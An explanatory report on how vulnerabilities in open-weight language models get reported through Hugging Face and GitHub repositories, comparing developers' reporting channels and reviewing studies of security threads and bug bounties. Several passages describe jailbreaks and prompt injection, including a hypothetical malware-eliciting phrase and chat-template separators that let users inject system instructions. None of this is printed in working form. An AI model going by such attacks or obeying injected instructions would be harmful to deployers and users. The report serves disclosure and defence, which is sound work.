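# Reporting vulnerabilities in open-weight language models through model repositories, and why some developers pay no bug bounties

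## Open-weight models, model repositories and vulnerability disclosure

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone may download and run. Developers usually publish the weights in a model repository, a page on a hosting platform that holds the model's files, its documentation and a public discussion area. Hugging Face, which runs the largest such platform, reported that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026).

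A student who discovers a short phrase that makes a popular open-weight model write working malware might not know whom to tell or what happens next, when thousands of people already have the model on their own machines. For software, makers and security researchers have spent some three decades developing coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then tells the public. There is much less agreement about how to disclose flaws in AI models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws. They write that researchers asked them more than once where to report a flaw that affected several developers' models, and often the answer was several places, each with its own form. Many finders post their jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse)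 on social media.

### What a developer publishes, and who ends up with it

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model is usually made. A developer designs an architecture, writes it in a deep-learning library such as PyTorch, trains it in several stages and saves the resulting weights as a file of billions of numbers, most commonly in a 16-bit format. To run the model, a user loads that file back into the library. The product is "mostly data with some code", roughly the reverse of an ordinary program.

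Along with the weight files, the developer uploads configuration files, which specify how the library should arrange the weights, and sometimes a loading script. Hugging Face hosts weights in the safetensors format, which stores them as plain data so that opening the file cannot run hidden code. Loading scripts lack this protection. The repository also has a model card, where the developer describes the training data, intended uses and known limits, and a discussion page, where any registered user can open a thread and anyone can read it.

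The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps people who find vulnerabilities work with software makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists five roles in a disclosure: the finder, the reporter (often the same person), the vendor who makes the product, the deployer who runs it, and a coordinator who helps the others when needed. Most of these roles also apply to open-weight models. The model's developer is the vendor, and a company that builds a customer-service chatbot on the model is a deployer. The chatbot's end users may find a flaw without knowing which model the chatbot uses or that a repository exists.

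The platform and the makers of derivative models fit these roles less well. The platform neither makes the model nor runs it for the deployer, but it controls the page where everyone downloads it. The maker of a derivative model, which is a fine-tuned, merged or compressed copy of someone else's model, is a deployer in relation to the original developer and a vendor to everyone who downloads the copy.

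In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August the count had reached 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives Alibaba's own figures of more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. The counts of derivatives probably differ because Hugging Face and Alibaba define the term differently. Even the lowest count is far too high for any developer to keep in touch with everyone who has a copy.

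Most repositories are far less popular than Qwen's, though. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. A procedure that suits Alibaba would make little sense for a hobbyist's fine-tune with forty downloads, even if it has the same flaw.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

People use these four words loosely, and a report can be misdirected as a result. The definitions below follow Longpre and colleagues, but the examples are invented.

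| Term | Meaning | Example in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety, security or other policy. The broadest term. | The developer's policy rules out ethnic slurs. The model avoids them in English and produces them in Polish. |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm. | A string of odd characters, pasted after any request, makes the model give instructions it would otherwise refuse. |
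| Hazard | A condition that may lead to harm, with or without an attacker. | The model gives too high a maximum dose for a common painkiller. |
| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has already occurred. | A reader follows the dosage advice and ends up in hospital. |

Vulnerabilities and hazards are less distinct than the table suggests. Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that security professionals say "vulnerability" and safety engineers say "hazard". Their reporting form sorts cases by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The jailbreak and the wrong dose differ mainly on the second point.

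Sidhpurwala and colleagues also distinguish security vulnerabilities from safety hazards by when they arise. A security vulnerability is present from the day the product ships, even if nobody has found it yet, whereas a safety hazard can appear years later in an unchanged file because people's expectations have changed. One society may also take offence at output that another finds harmless. The researchers concede that vulnerabilities and hazards overlap in generative models. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, is a security attack, but it can make the model produce toxic output or leak someone's medical records.

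The choice of word affects where people can report a problem. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google's forms, and one of OpenAI's two, accept only vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a model giving the wrong dose of a painkiller would have to report it elsewhere.

### How disclosure works in software

CERT/CC adapted its phases from an international standard on handling vulnerabilities, ISO/IEC 30111. With the acknowledgement and the advisory set out as steps of their own, the sequence runs like this:

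1. The finder writes up the vulnerability and reports it privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator if necessary. In the United States the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is one such coordinator. It opened a new system for these cases, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, as French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reported; the system it replaces had been in use since 2020, with CERT/CC as host.
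2. The vendor acknowledges the report and tells the finder what to expect, including the length of the embargo, the period in which both sides keep the matter private.
3. The vendor triages the report, which means checking whether it is right, how serious it is and what it should displace in the queue.
4. The vendor prepares a patch or a workaround, and the reporter confirms that it works.
5. The vendor writes an advisory, a notice that tells users which versions have the problem and what to do. The advisory normally carries a CVE number. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue with one identifier per vulnerability, so that two people can be sure they mean the same bug. Organisations with the status of CVE Numbering Authority issue the numbers, and the US non-profit MITRE handles disputes.
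6. Everyone publishes together, and deployers install the fix. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives simultaneous disclosure by coordinator, vendor and reporter as the programme's goal.

Reports are kept private before publication because, as CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains, public knowledge of a vulnerability helps attackers if deployers have no way to reduce the risk. An embargo allows time to develop a mitigation. It also has to end, since a vendor who could keep a report private forever would have little reason to hurry. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly accelerated companies' patches.

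People who embargo software vulnerabilities assume, usually without saying so, that users will have a fix to install when the embargo ends.

### A contact, a programme and a bounty

Vendors that invite vulnerability reports differ widely in what they commit to. The minimum is a published security contact, which may be just an email address. By convention, websites put this in a small text file named security.txt, which CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* lists among the ways to publish a policy. With only a contact, the finder knows where to send a report but not whether anyone will answer, which flaws count, or whether the company might take legal action.

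A vulnerability disclosure programme fills those gaps with published rules. The fullest recent official advice is CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed's summary, it warns that general customer-support channels are a poor substitute because staff may overlook a report, undervalue it or disclose it by accident. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that the guide recommends that vendors state what testing they allow, what a report must contain, how long embargoes last and how they will credit finders. The guide also recommends a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who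 test and report in good faith. It advises against blanket secrecy agreements and recommends publishing the eventual notice on a page that needs no login or payment.

CISA (2019) defined a bug bounty as a programme that pays researchers "for valid and impactful findings". Its directive required US federal civilian agencies to have a disclosure policy but let them decide whether to pay. CISA (2024) repeats that bounties are optional and adds that an agency that wants one must set the amounts and fund it itself. The 2026 guide suggests offering a bounty, which a vendor can have an outside company run.

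By this standard, it is not unusual for a developer to pay nothing for reports. A developer with no written rules, no private reporting channel and no safe harbour falls well short of the standard, whether or not it pays. These two complaints are easy to confuse when a model developer has neither a disclosure programme nor a bounty.

Money still matters to finders, who can sometimes sell a flaw to someone other than the people who could fix it. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, written for volunteer-run software projects, reminds maintainers that reporters have done them a favour and that there are incentives not to report, "sometimes including cash".

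Coordinated disclosure and bug bounties are both older than the current AI industry. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since it was founded in 1988, the year the Morris worm disabled much of the early internet. Netscape is usually credited with the first modern bounty, offered in 1995 for bugs in a test version of its Navigator browser. Twitter ran an early AI bounty in 2021 for bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and by 2023 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had programmes that covered at least some flaws in their AI products.

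### Where released weights differ

Two features of open-weight models make the disclosure sequence used for software harder to apply. The first is that the developer does not control the running copies. A company that serves a model from its own computers can quickly change it for every user. A company that has released the weights can upload a better version and ask people to switch, but saved copies of the old version and models derived from it still work, which limits what a repair can achieve. Software has a milder form of this problem, since many deployers never install patches.

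The other feature is that many flaws in a model are learned behaviour. When a program leaks passwords, somebody can in principle find the faulty line and rewrite it. The wrong painkiller dose comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there is no such line to rewrite. An error in the loading script is still an ordinary bug, and the ordinary sequence suits it well. Flaws in the behaviour of the weights are harder even to triage. Longpre and colleagues note that models are probabilistic and lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If a jailbreak works three times in a hundred, it is unclear whether the report is valid, or how low the rate must fall after a repair for the flaw to count as fixed.

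Open weights make vulnerability reports easier to verify. Downloaded weights do not change, so anyone who doubts a report can run the same weights with the same settings. With a hosted model, users often cannot tell which version they are using, and a finder may be unable to reproduce a problem after the company has changed something.

Developers describe how they handle reports of vulnerabilities in the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it originated with the G7 governments, which wanted a way to monitor whether companies follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI. It opened in February 2025. The current form, OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, asks whether an organisation can receive reports of risks,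 incidents or vulnerabilities from outsiders, and what it offers in return. The options include paid rewards, disclosure programmes with safe harbour, and public recognition. The OECD publishes the answers without verifying them, and its list had 60 submissions in late November 2026. One is ABEJA's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The Japanese company says in it that it takes vulnerability reports through the repository where it publishes its model and has no incentive programme for them.

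## How a report reaches a developer through a repository

ABEJA briefly addresses outside reports in its answers, which the OECD published on 18 November 2025. It says that reporting mechanisms "are available through the repository where the LLM is published" and that it does "not utilize incentive programs". In reply to a separate question about third parties, it says the repository "facilitates open discussion", which lets outsiders submit reports. ABEJA also posts public notices of vulnerabilities and incidents on the repository for users of its open models, and notifies users of its hosted services on the service's own screen.

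ABEJA does not say which repository or platform to use for reports. The only repository link in its answers appears under a different question and leads to a GitHub page about training data. GitHub has a private reporting form, but Hugging Face describes nothing similar for its model pages, so someone who finds a flaw cannot tell from the answers whether they can report it privately. ABEJA also gives no email address for reports, no deadline for a reply, no list of the flaws it accepts and no safe harbour, and it does not explain why it pays no bug bounties.

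ABEJA describes an internal cycle, based on ISO standards, in which staff identify vulnerabilities, rank them, respond and reassess. It also keeps records of incident reports. It does not explain who reads the repository or how a public thread would enter that cycle. In November 2025 it had not yet released an upgraded version of its model, so a finder had no past repair by which to judge the process.

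These gaps may mean little, because the questionnaire allows one-line answers and ABEJA may have a private contact that it did not mention. The answers are also a year old. On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list had no newer report from ABEJA, although Rakuten, Fujitsu, KDDI and several other Japanese companies had filed second reports. If the answers are complete, someone who finds a vulnerability can report it only through whatever features the platform provides.

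### A thread or a proposed change on the model page

On Hugging Face, those features are in the Community tab of the model page. The company launched the tab in May 2022 and opened it to any community member (Hugging Face, *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions*, 2022). The tab lists discussions and pull requests (proposed changes to the repository's files) together, and Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* describes the two as essentially the same. Nguyen, Le and Babar note in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that the platform has no dedicated section for issues.

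A report of a serious vulnerability therefore joins the same queue as everything else. In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had entries numbered 167 to 178 that were all less than two weeks old. One was a question about safety, listed between a set of evaluation results and an edit to the readme file.

A pull request suits an error in a loading script, since the finder can supply the corrected line. The finder uploads the changed files to a special branch inside the developer's repository, and the developer can then merge them. The pull request also makes the error public, because anyone can open the "Files changed" view and compare the old code with the new before the developer acts. Marking the request as a draft prevents merging but doesn't hide it from other users.

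By default, the developer's staff receive notifications of a new thread by email and on the website. Hugging Face's *Notifications* explains that members of an organisation automatically watch all its repositories. Each member can turn off the emails, mute a repository or mute a single thread. If a finder mentions a staff member's username, that person is notified even if they have muted the repository, but not if they have muted the thread.

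Outsiders can also subscribe, but only to everything a user or organisation publishes. A deployer who wants to hear about vulnerabilities in one Qwen model has to watch all of the Qwen team's repositories or mute the others one at a time. The finder of a vulnerability is not guaranteed a reply.

People with write access to the repository can moderate a thread in several ways, but a working jailbreak posted there may remain readable. Closing the thread hides it from readers who filter for open threads, but it can still be read. Locking it prevents new comments and leaves the old ones up. If a moderator edits the jailbreak out of a comment, Hugging Face adds a link to the edit history, so the original text is probably one click away.

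Hiding a comment is the only action that removes its content, and Hugging Face warns that this is irreversible. Nobody can read the comment afterwards, including the developer, so a maintainer who hides a jailbreak before copying it loses the report. Readers can still see that a comment was hidden. Nine comments under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its notice about a break-in that July, show only a placeholder for hidden text.

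The owner of a repository can also block a user from posting there, or turn off discussions and pull requests in the settings. If a developer takes reports only through the repository's open discussions, turning discussions off closes its only reporting channel.

### The button for reporting a repository

Every Hugging Face repository has a menu with the option "Report the repository". According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the user picks a reason and writes a description, and the platform opens a public discussion, so the report does not go privately to the platform's staff. The reasons are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that does not work, and "other", so a security vulnerability has no category of its own. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the user must log in first, and the conversation appears in the repository's Community tab.

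A report about a dangerous model opens a public thread on the model owner's page, whereas the platform's moderation team reviews reports about individual comments.

This arrangement is awkward when the report is about the owner. One user filed a report on a Hugging Face page called Qwen3.7-plus, which belonged to an account with no evident connection to Alibaba. In the title, the user called the page an "empty misleading model repo" and linked it to a suspicious storage area set up for prompt injection. The report was the only thread on the page. The accused owner has write access and so can lock the thread or hide its comments. The real Qwen team would get no automatic notice, since the page is not theirs.

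Hugging Face does not commit to answering these reports within a set time or say which staff read them. Its *Reports on the Hub* presents them as a form of self-government, in which users point out a missing content warning, the owner adds it, and the community closes the report. That can work well when a label is missing and the owner is willing to add it, but a jailbreak is much harder to fix, and the owner may not know how.

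### The platform's own security address

Hugging Face also has a private channel for reports. Its *Security* page gives an email address for security questions, and the company repeated the address in its July 2026 incident notice for anyone who wanted to report a concern. Anyone can write to it, but Hugging Face does not promise to reply. A model's maintainers do not receive these reports, so they cannot close or hide them.

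The address suits flaws in things that Hugging Face makes or hosts, such as a hole in the website or an uploaded file with hidden code. A forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, quotes documentation in which the company asks users to get in touch about files they think are unsafe. Hugging Face also has a private bug bounty, according to a copy of the security policy for Transformers, its library for loading and running models, that a user posted on Hugging Face. People who find flaws have to email the same address to request access to the bounty.

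Hugging Face's invitations do not cover the learned behaviour of other companies' models. It could forward an email about a DeepSeek jailbreak to DeepSeek, or take down the model's page, but it promises neither, and it cannot retrain the weights.

A private report can stall even when it concerns the platform's own software. Kemerer (2026), in a notice for CERT/CC, describes a vulnerability that Prasanna Dabi found in a Hugging Face library. One function wrote files from an untrusted repository to the user's disk before asking whether the user trusted it, and left them there if the user said no. A later, trusted load could then run the attacker's files. According to the notice, Hugging Face was told on 4 August 2026, and its status is "Unknown". When Kemerer wrote, the company had supplied no patch or advisory. Because a coordinator was involved, users at least got advice on which function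 to avoid and which folder to clear.

### Issues and private reports on GitHub

Many model developers also use GitHub, a code-hosting platform, for their documentation and the programs that run their models. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a public thread, on a public repository that accepts them. Whether a maintainer is notified depends on their personal settings, which GitHub's *Configuring notifications* explains can limit notifications to certain kinds of event in a repository or ignore it entirely. Maintainers can close an issue or, as GitHub's *Managing reported content in your organization's repository* mentions, lock the conversation. GitHub does not promise that maintainers will answer the finder.

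A flaw can become public without the maintainer ever responding to the report. An entry dated 9 November 2026 on stack.watch, a site that lists CVE records, describes a flaw in the Hugging Face project finetrainers that let an attacker run code remotely. An exploit was already public. Someone had reported the problem early on through an issue, but the project had not responded.

GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* describes two better routes. The standard one is to write to the contact listed in the repository's security policy, a file usually called SECURITY.md. The other is private vulnerability reporting, a GitHub form that owners have to switch on for each repository or across an organisation. A repository can have either one without the other.

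GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* explains that anyone can use the form if it is turned on for the repository. The finder opens the repository's security tab and clicks "Report a vulnerability". By default, the form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact. After submission, GitHub credits the finder on a draft advisory that the public cannot see and offers a temporary private copy of the code where the finder and developer can work on a fix.

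GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* describes the maintainer's side. The report arrives with the status "Triage". The maintainer can accept it, ask questions or close it, and GitHub recommends explaining a rejection where possible. Maintainers can also write comments to one another that the finder cannot read.

The form still does not guarantee that a person will see the report. GitHub shows the finder a confirmation that it has notified the maintainers, but it notifies only administrators and security managers who have notifications turned on and watch the repository for all activity or for security alerts. A finder could apparently see the confirmation even if nobody was notified.

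GitHub also limits the number of reports, to protect maintainers from spam. One person can file five reports a day with a single repository and 25 a day across all repositories. Each repository accepts ten a day in total unless its owner changes the limit. Ten is plenty for most code but could be too few for a popular model in the week after release, when many people are trying jailbreaks at once.

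Owners can rewrite the form, according to GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository*. A model developer could add questions about the exact version of the weights, the sampling settings, and how many attempts out of a hundred succeeded. Developers will need those details to judge a flaw that appears only some of the time.

GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023) describes one report made through the form. Jonathan Gregson, a security tester, found a vulnerability in JSON5, widely used software for reading data files. He opened a public issue to ask the maintainer, Jordan, how to submit it. Jordan wanted to avoid both a public discussion and a long email thread. The two first tried another company's reporting service but never heard back. Jordan then switched on GitHub's form, which was still in public testing, and asked Gregson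 to file the report there. The fix set off more than 11 million alerts to projects that used the software. GitHub tells the story to promote its own product, but it shows how a reporter can use a public issue only to make contact and send the details through the private form.

Hugging Face says it modelled its discussions on GitHub's issues and pull requests and aimed to build a simpler version. That version has no way to report a problem privately.

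### The channels that developers name

A developer can make up for this by listing a private contact on the model page. The table below compares ABEJA's answers with the model pages of four larger developers: DeepSeek's card for V4-Pro, Qwen's GitHub page for Qwen3.8, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*.

| Developer | Page and date | Public route | Private route |
|---|---|---|---|
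| ABEJA | OECD answers, November 2025 | Open discussion on the repository | None |
| DeepSeek | Model card, July 2026 | "Raise an issue" | General service email address |
| Qwen | GitHub page, August 2026 | GitHub issues and discussions; Discord and WeChat groups | None |
| Google DeepMind | Model card, July 2026 | None | Mentions ways to flag misuse, with no link or address |
| OpenAI | Model card, September 2025 | None | None |

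None of the five gives an address meant for security reports or explains what happens to a report after it arrives. DeepSeek comes closest with an email address for "any questions", but this is a general support channel, the kind that CISA's guide warns against. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek's card has the same line. The instruction to "raise an issue" could mean a thread on the model page or an issue on GitHub, since Hugging Face has no issues section. The technical documentation that DeepSeek (2026) published in April gives no reporting contact and refers readers to the Hugging Face card for technical details.

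Qwen, by contrast, offers several routes but doesn't say which is for vulnerabilities. Its GitHub page invites questions as issues and ideas as discussions, and suggests Discord or WeChat for messages to the research and product teams. In August 2026 the GitHub repository had 3,900 stars, which users give to projects they like, and 30 watchers. A report filed there would automatically reach few people, though some of the 30 watchers may well be the right ones.

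Google DeepMind writes on the Gemma card that it provides "reporting mechanisms for users to flag misuse", without saying where to find them. Some flaws also involve no misuse, such as Gemma recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

A company may have a reporting channel that its model page doesn't mention. The survey by Longpre and colleagues shows that Google and OpenAI both run report forms elsewhere, and an experienced finder would know to look for them. Someone who starts from the model page, though, gets no directions to those forms. The OpenAI card in the table is more than a year old and may have changed.

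The licences don't include a contact for reporting problems either. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, while Google and OpenAI use Apache 2.0 for these models. Both are standard texts that disclaim any warranty.

That leaves the Community tab, which Hugging Face supplies whether or not the developer mentions it. People were using it in August 2026 on the page for Hugging Face's copy of Qwen3.6, and earlier that summer on the pages for Google's *gemma-4-31B-it* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*. In practice, these larger developers have the same channel that ABEJA lists, but they have not told the OECD or anyone else that it is for vulnerabilities.

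### One jailbreak, by thread and by email

Suppose the student with the malware phrase is running a copy of the model that a volunteer compressed to fit on a laptop.

She first opens a thread on the volunteer's page, where she downloaded the model. The volunteer gets a notice unless he has muted the page, but the original developer gets none. The volunteer did not train the model and may not know whom to tell either. If he deletes the repository, her thread will presumably disappear with it.

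Suppose instead that she traces the copy back to the original, confirms that the phrase works there too, and posts it on the developer's page. The staff who watch the page get a notice, as does any outsider who watches the organisation. Deployers who see it can block the phrase in their own chatbots the same day, and other users, including people who want malware, can confirm that it works. If the team has moved on to its next model and muted this page, the thread may go unanswered while the phrase stays public, though everyone can at least see that nobody has answered.

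A developer who responds will want the phrase removed from the page. The safest order is to copy the comment, hide it, and then contact the student privately. The thread has no private messaging, so they still need an email address.

If she begins with email, she finds an address on only one of the five pages in the table, and it is DeepSeek's general mailbox. She sends the phrase, the version of the weights, her settings and the number of successes in a hundred tries. The person who opens the message may usually handle billing questions and may mistake it for a complaint about bad answers. She has no case number or public page to check, so she cannot tell whether the company has lost her report, rejected it or started on a repair. Meanwhile, deployers learn nothing, and another finder who comes across the same phrase cannot know that someone has already reported it.

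GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* says that people who cannot find a private inbox post publicly, write to the wrong person, or give up. For repositories without a private form or a policy to follow, GitHub recommends opening a public issue that asks only for a security contact. Gregson began in much the same way with JSON5. The student can do this in a Hugging Face thread and mention a member of the developer's staff, so that the person is notified even if the page is muted. If nobody answers, she has a dated public record of her request that does not reveal the phrase.

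## What people report in public repository discussions

Nguyen and colleagues searched 205,667 Hugging Face discussions and 2,022,955 issues, pull requests and discussions from connected GitHub projects for security problems. Most of the problems they found were ordinary software problems. Far fewer threads concerned how a model behaves, and those problems had few remedies.

### How the researchers found the security threads

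The researchers began with the 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one like and one download on 20 January 2025. They searched the models' documentation for links to GitHub and found 8,972 links between projects on the two platforms. They then downloaded those projects' discussions and removed 86,421 posts by 36 bot accounts. The data therefore excludes any model with no GitHub link on its page, even if its Community tab is active.

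A search for "security", "vulnerability", "CVE" and similar terms matched about 1% of the threads. Many matches had nothing to do with security. In one, a developer asking how to run a model had pasted in a log file that contained the word "vulnerabilities". The researchers read 723 of the matches and marked 427 as describing a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model, a dataset or related software.

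They then trained several small language models on these examples to find security-related threads that used none of the keywords. A model called distilBERT performed best overall. On 100 further threads without keywords, its classifications had a Matthews correlation of 0.79 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The best general-purpose model they tried, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with six examples in its prompt, reached 0.48. Newer models might well do better.

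| | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Threads collected | 205,667 | 2,022,955 |
| Threads with a security keyword | 252 | 23,962 |
| Classifier's correlation with human labels | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Further threads the classifier picked out | 8,421 (4%) | 304,002 (15%) |
| Security threads among the 100 test threads | 7 of 35 (20%) | 11 of 65 (17%) |
| Security threads from 2024 | 4,773 | 83,561 |

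With the threads that the researchers had confirmed by hand, the total came to 312,868. Hugging Face supplied less than 3% of them.

The Hugging Face count may be much too low. People who read 35 threads from the platform judged seven (20%) to be about security, but the classifier flagged only 4% of the whole collection. Either the classifier missed most of the security threads on Hugging Face or the 35 threads were unusual. The two GitHub figures, 17% and 15%, are close.

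The classifier also included some threads by mistake. The researchers later read a sample of the threads it had picked out and rejected 116 of them, or 13.3%. One rejected thread proposed adding user permissions to a program and described no vulnerability. If the rejection rate is the same across all 312,868 threads, roughly 40,000 of them don't belong in the total.

### Crashes, unsafe files and old packages

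The researchers read 753 confirmed security threads, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, and labelled every problem and every proposed solution in them. A thread could receive several labels.

| Theme | Example of a problem | Problem labels | Solution labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | A model file that runs hidden code when opened | 945 (62%) | 369 (53%) |
| External tools and services | An outdated package with a known vulnerability | 339 (22%) | 289 (41%) |
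| Model | A prompt that makes the model write malware | 164 (11%) | 33 (5%) |
| Data | A training set with links to phishing sites | 77 (5%) | 6 (1%) |

The most common problem was incompatibility between files, software and hardware, which appeared in 35% of the threads. In one, Google's long-t5-local-large crashed because the software did not recognise a file type. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a security issue because a crash makes a system unavailable, though many security teams would call it a bug and send it elsewhere.

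Other categories are closer to what a security team expects. Problems with third-party packages appeared in 24% of the threads, and flaws that let an attacker run code or reach protected files appeared in 23%. The researchers found 85 mentions of unsafe file formats, mostly pickle, an older Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file.

Model behaviour came up less often. About 11% of the threads concerned a model's output and 8% its input, so at most 18% concerned either. Some of these threads were about the kind of flaw the student found. In one about AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool for training models, someone reported that certain prompts could make models write ransomware and keyloggers. Others were about problems closer to malfunctions, such as a Mistral model that kept producing empty text until the service crashed.

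These percentages combine the two platforms and give Hugging Face almost half the weight, although it supplied very few of the threads in the full collection. People probably raise a model's behaviour more often on the model's own page than in a code project. If so, the combined percentages understate how common such threads are on Hugging Face and overstate how common they are in the full collection.

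A maintainer would also have to separate vulnerabilities from misunderstandings. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, analysed 612 developer posts about settings that allow a model's own code to run on the user's computer. Only 39 came from Hugging Face, and most of the rest were GitHub issues and pull requests. Some developers feared malicious code, while others complained that a setting did not work or wrongly believed that it only let the software read a model's metadata. A post based on that mistaken belief will read like a request for technical help, even though the developer may be taking a serious risk without knowing it.

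False alarms also create work for model owners. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owner of a text-classification model asked where to report that the platform had wrongly flagged it as unsafe. The person who replied was unsure of the procedure and guessed at the right page.

### How many threads contained an answer

Nguyen and colleagues give no total for threads with a usable answer. Solutions for vulnerable packages, the most common of the eight kinds, appeared in 24% of the threads, and the figures for all eight kinds add up to 82%. Between 24% and 82% of the threads therefore contained at least one proposed solution, depending on how much the kinds overlap.

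The researchers counted suggestions and general good practice as solutions, along with actual code changes, so a proposed solution may not have worked or may never have been tried.

The researchers found far more solutions for software problems than for model problems. A problem in a third-party package usually has a definite remedy, such as upgrading or replacing the package, and they found 192 solutions of this kind for 201 reported problems. For models, they found 33 solutions for 164 reported problems. Most of those 33 involved rewriting the prompt format, changing the rule for when the model stops writing, or filtering its output, without changing the weights.

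The count of 33 understates how much people helped with model problems, because a solution could fall under a different theme from its problem. In a thread about images crafted to deceive a model, for instance, someone proposed that TensorFlow, the software that runs the model, check its input more carefully. The researchers filed this fix under software. Even so, they conclude that developers mostly work around a model's flaws and treat the model as a black box.

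Only 320 of the 312,868 threads, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE number, the formal identifier used to track a vulnerability. Most threads probably never needed one, since so many describe crashes and configuration trouble.

Public threads can be very useful when an attack is already under way. Attackers once used a flaw in the release process of Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, to publish versions of its package that installed cryptocurrency miners. Keeping the flaw secret would not have protected anyone, because the attackers already knew about it. Users noticed that the package differed from the code on GitHub and reported the difference there. People whose projects depended on the package opened further threads, and the main thread drew more than 150 interactions as developers worked out what had happened and how to limit the damage.

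### Threads about two language models

In the Hugging Face discussion *Chat template*, the user bartowski pointed out a mismatch in a chat model that NVIDIA had built on Meta's Llama 3. A chat template turns a conversation into a single text for the model and marks who is speaking. The template on the model card used ordinary words such as "User", while a configuration file used Llama 3's special markers. NVIDIA replied that the card was right and that it had reused Llama 3's file but had now updated it. The reply is dated 2 May, evidently in 2024.

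Anyone who relied on the old file was giving the model text in a format that was not used in that training. NVIDIA confirmed this in *About tokens used in this model*, where another user, icoicqico, asked about the markers.

The update did not fix a related weakness. Nguyen and colleagues cite a thread about NVIDIA's Llama3-ChatQA-1.5-70B, in which a developer warned that using ordinary words as separators in a template exposes the model to prompt injection. An attacker can type the same words to make the model treat part of a message as a system instruction. NVIDIA could correct a mismatched file in minutes, but changing the format would probably require more training.

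The other model is a volunteer's version of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained on data from which many refusals had been removed. In *Why does it insert so many unsolicited http-links?*, the user ai2p complained that the model kept adding web links nobody had asked for. One person guessed that the removed refusals had included refusals to browse the internet. The undated thread has no fix or confirmed cause. Nguyen and colleagues class the behavior as a data problem and note that such links could lead people to phishing sites.

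The volunteer, reeducator (2023), was still maintaining the *vicuna-13b-free* files that spring. The change log for 5 to 26 May 2023 records renamed folders, moved files and two new conversions of the compressed version, but no retraining.

Another bug in the same model, which sometimes made it produce the end-of-reply marker too early, got a better response. reeducator added a notice to the model card that linked to the discussion and gave a sentence users could add to their prompts as a workaround. The notice works much like a software advisory, although it gives no affected version and the workaround only makes the problem less frequent.

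Requests for safer file formats are easier to satisfy. After MoonRide posted *Please use safetensors, not pickle*, the developers of an image generator agreed to replace their pickle files, and MoonRide closed the thread. In *Suspicious Pickle?*, the user JohnEDSAR reported that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged the files in another repository. Nothing in the thread obliged the owner to act. The owner didn't see the point of converting the files and asked whether the platform did anything beyond flagging.

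### Paid reports on huntr

huntr is a bug bounty platform for open-source AI software, and its reports are much more structured. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, presented a preliminary study of them as a conference poster. They asked which vulnerabilities people report most often in AI projects, how the people responsible handle them, and how the reports compare with those on other software.

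The collection contained 6,427 public reports, including some that reviewers had marked as spam, not applicable or informative. Most of the reports on AI projects dated from 30 September 2023 to 25 February 2025, after the security company Protect AI had bought huntr and narrowed it to AI. The reports on other software dated from September 2021 to September 2023.

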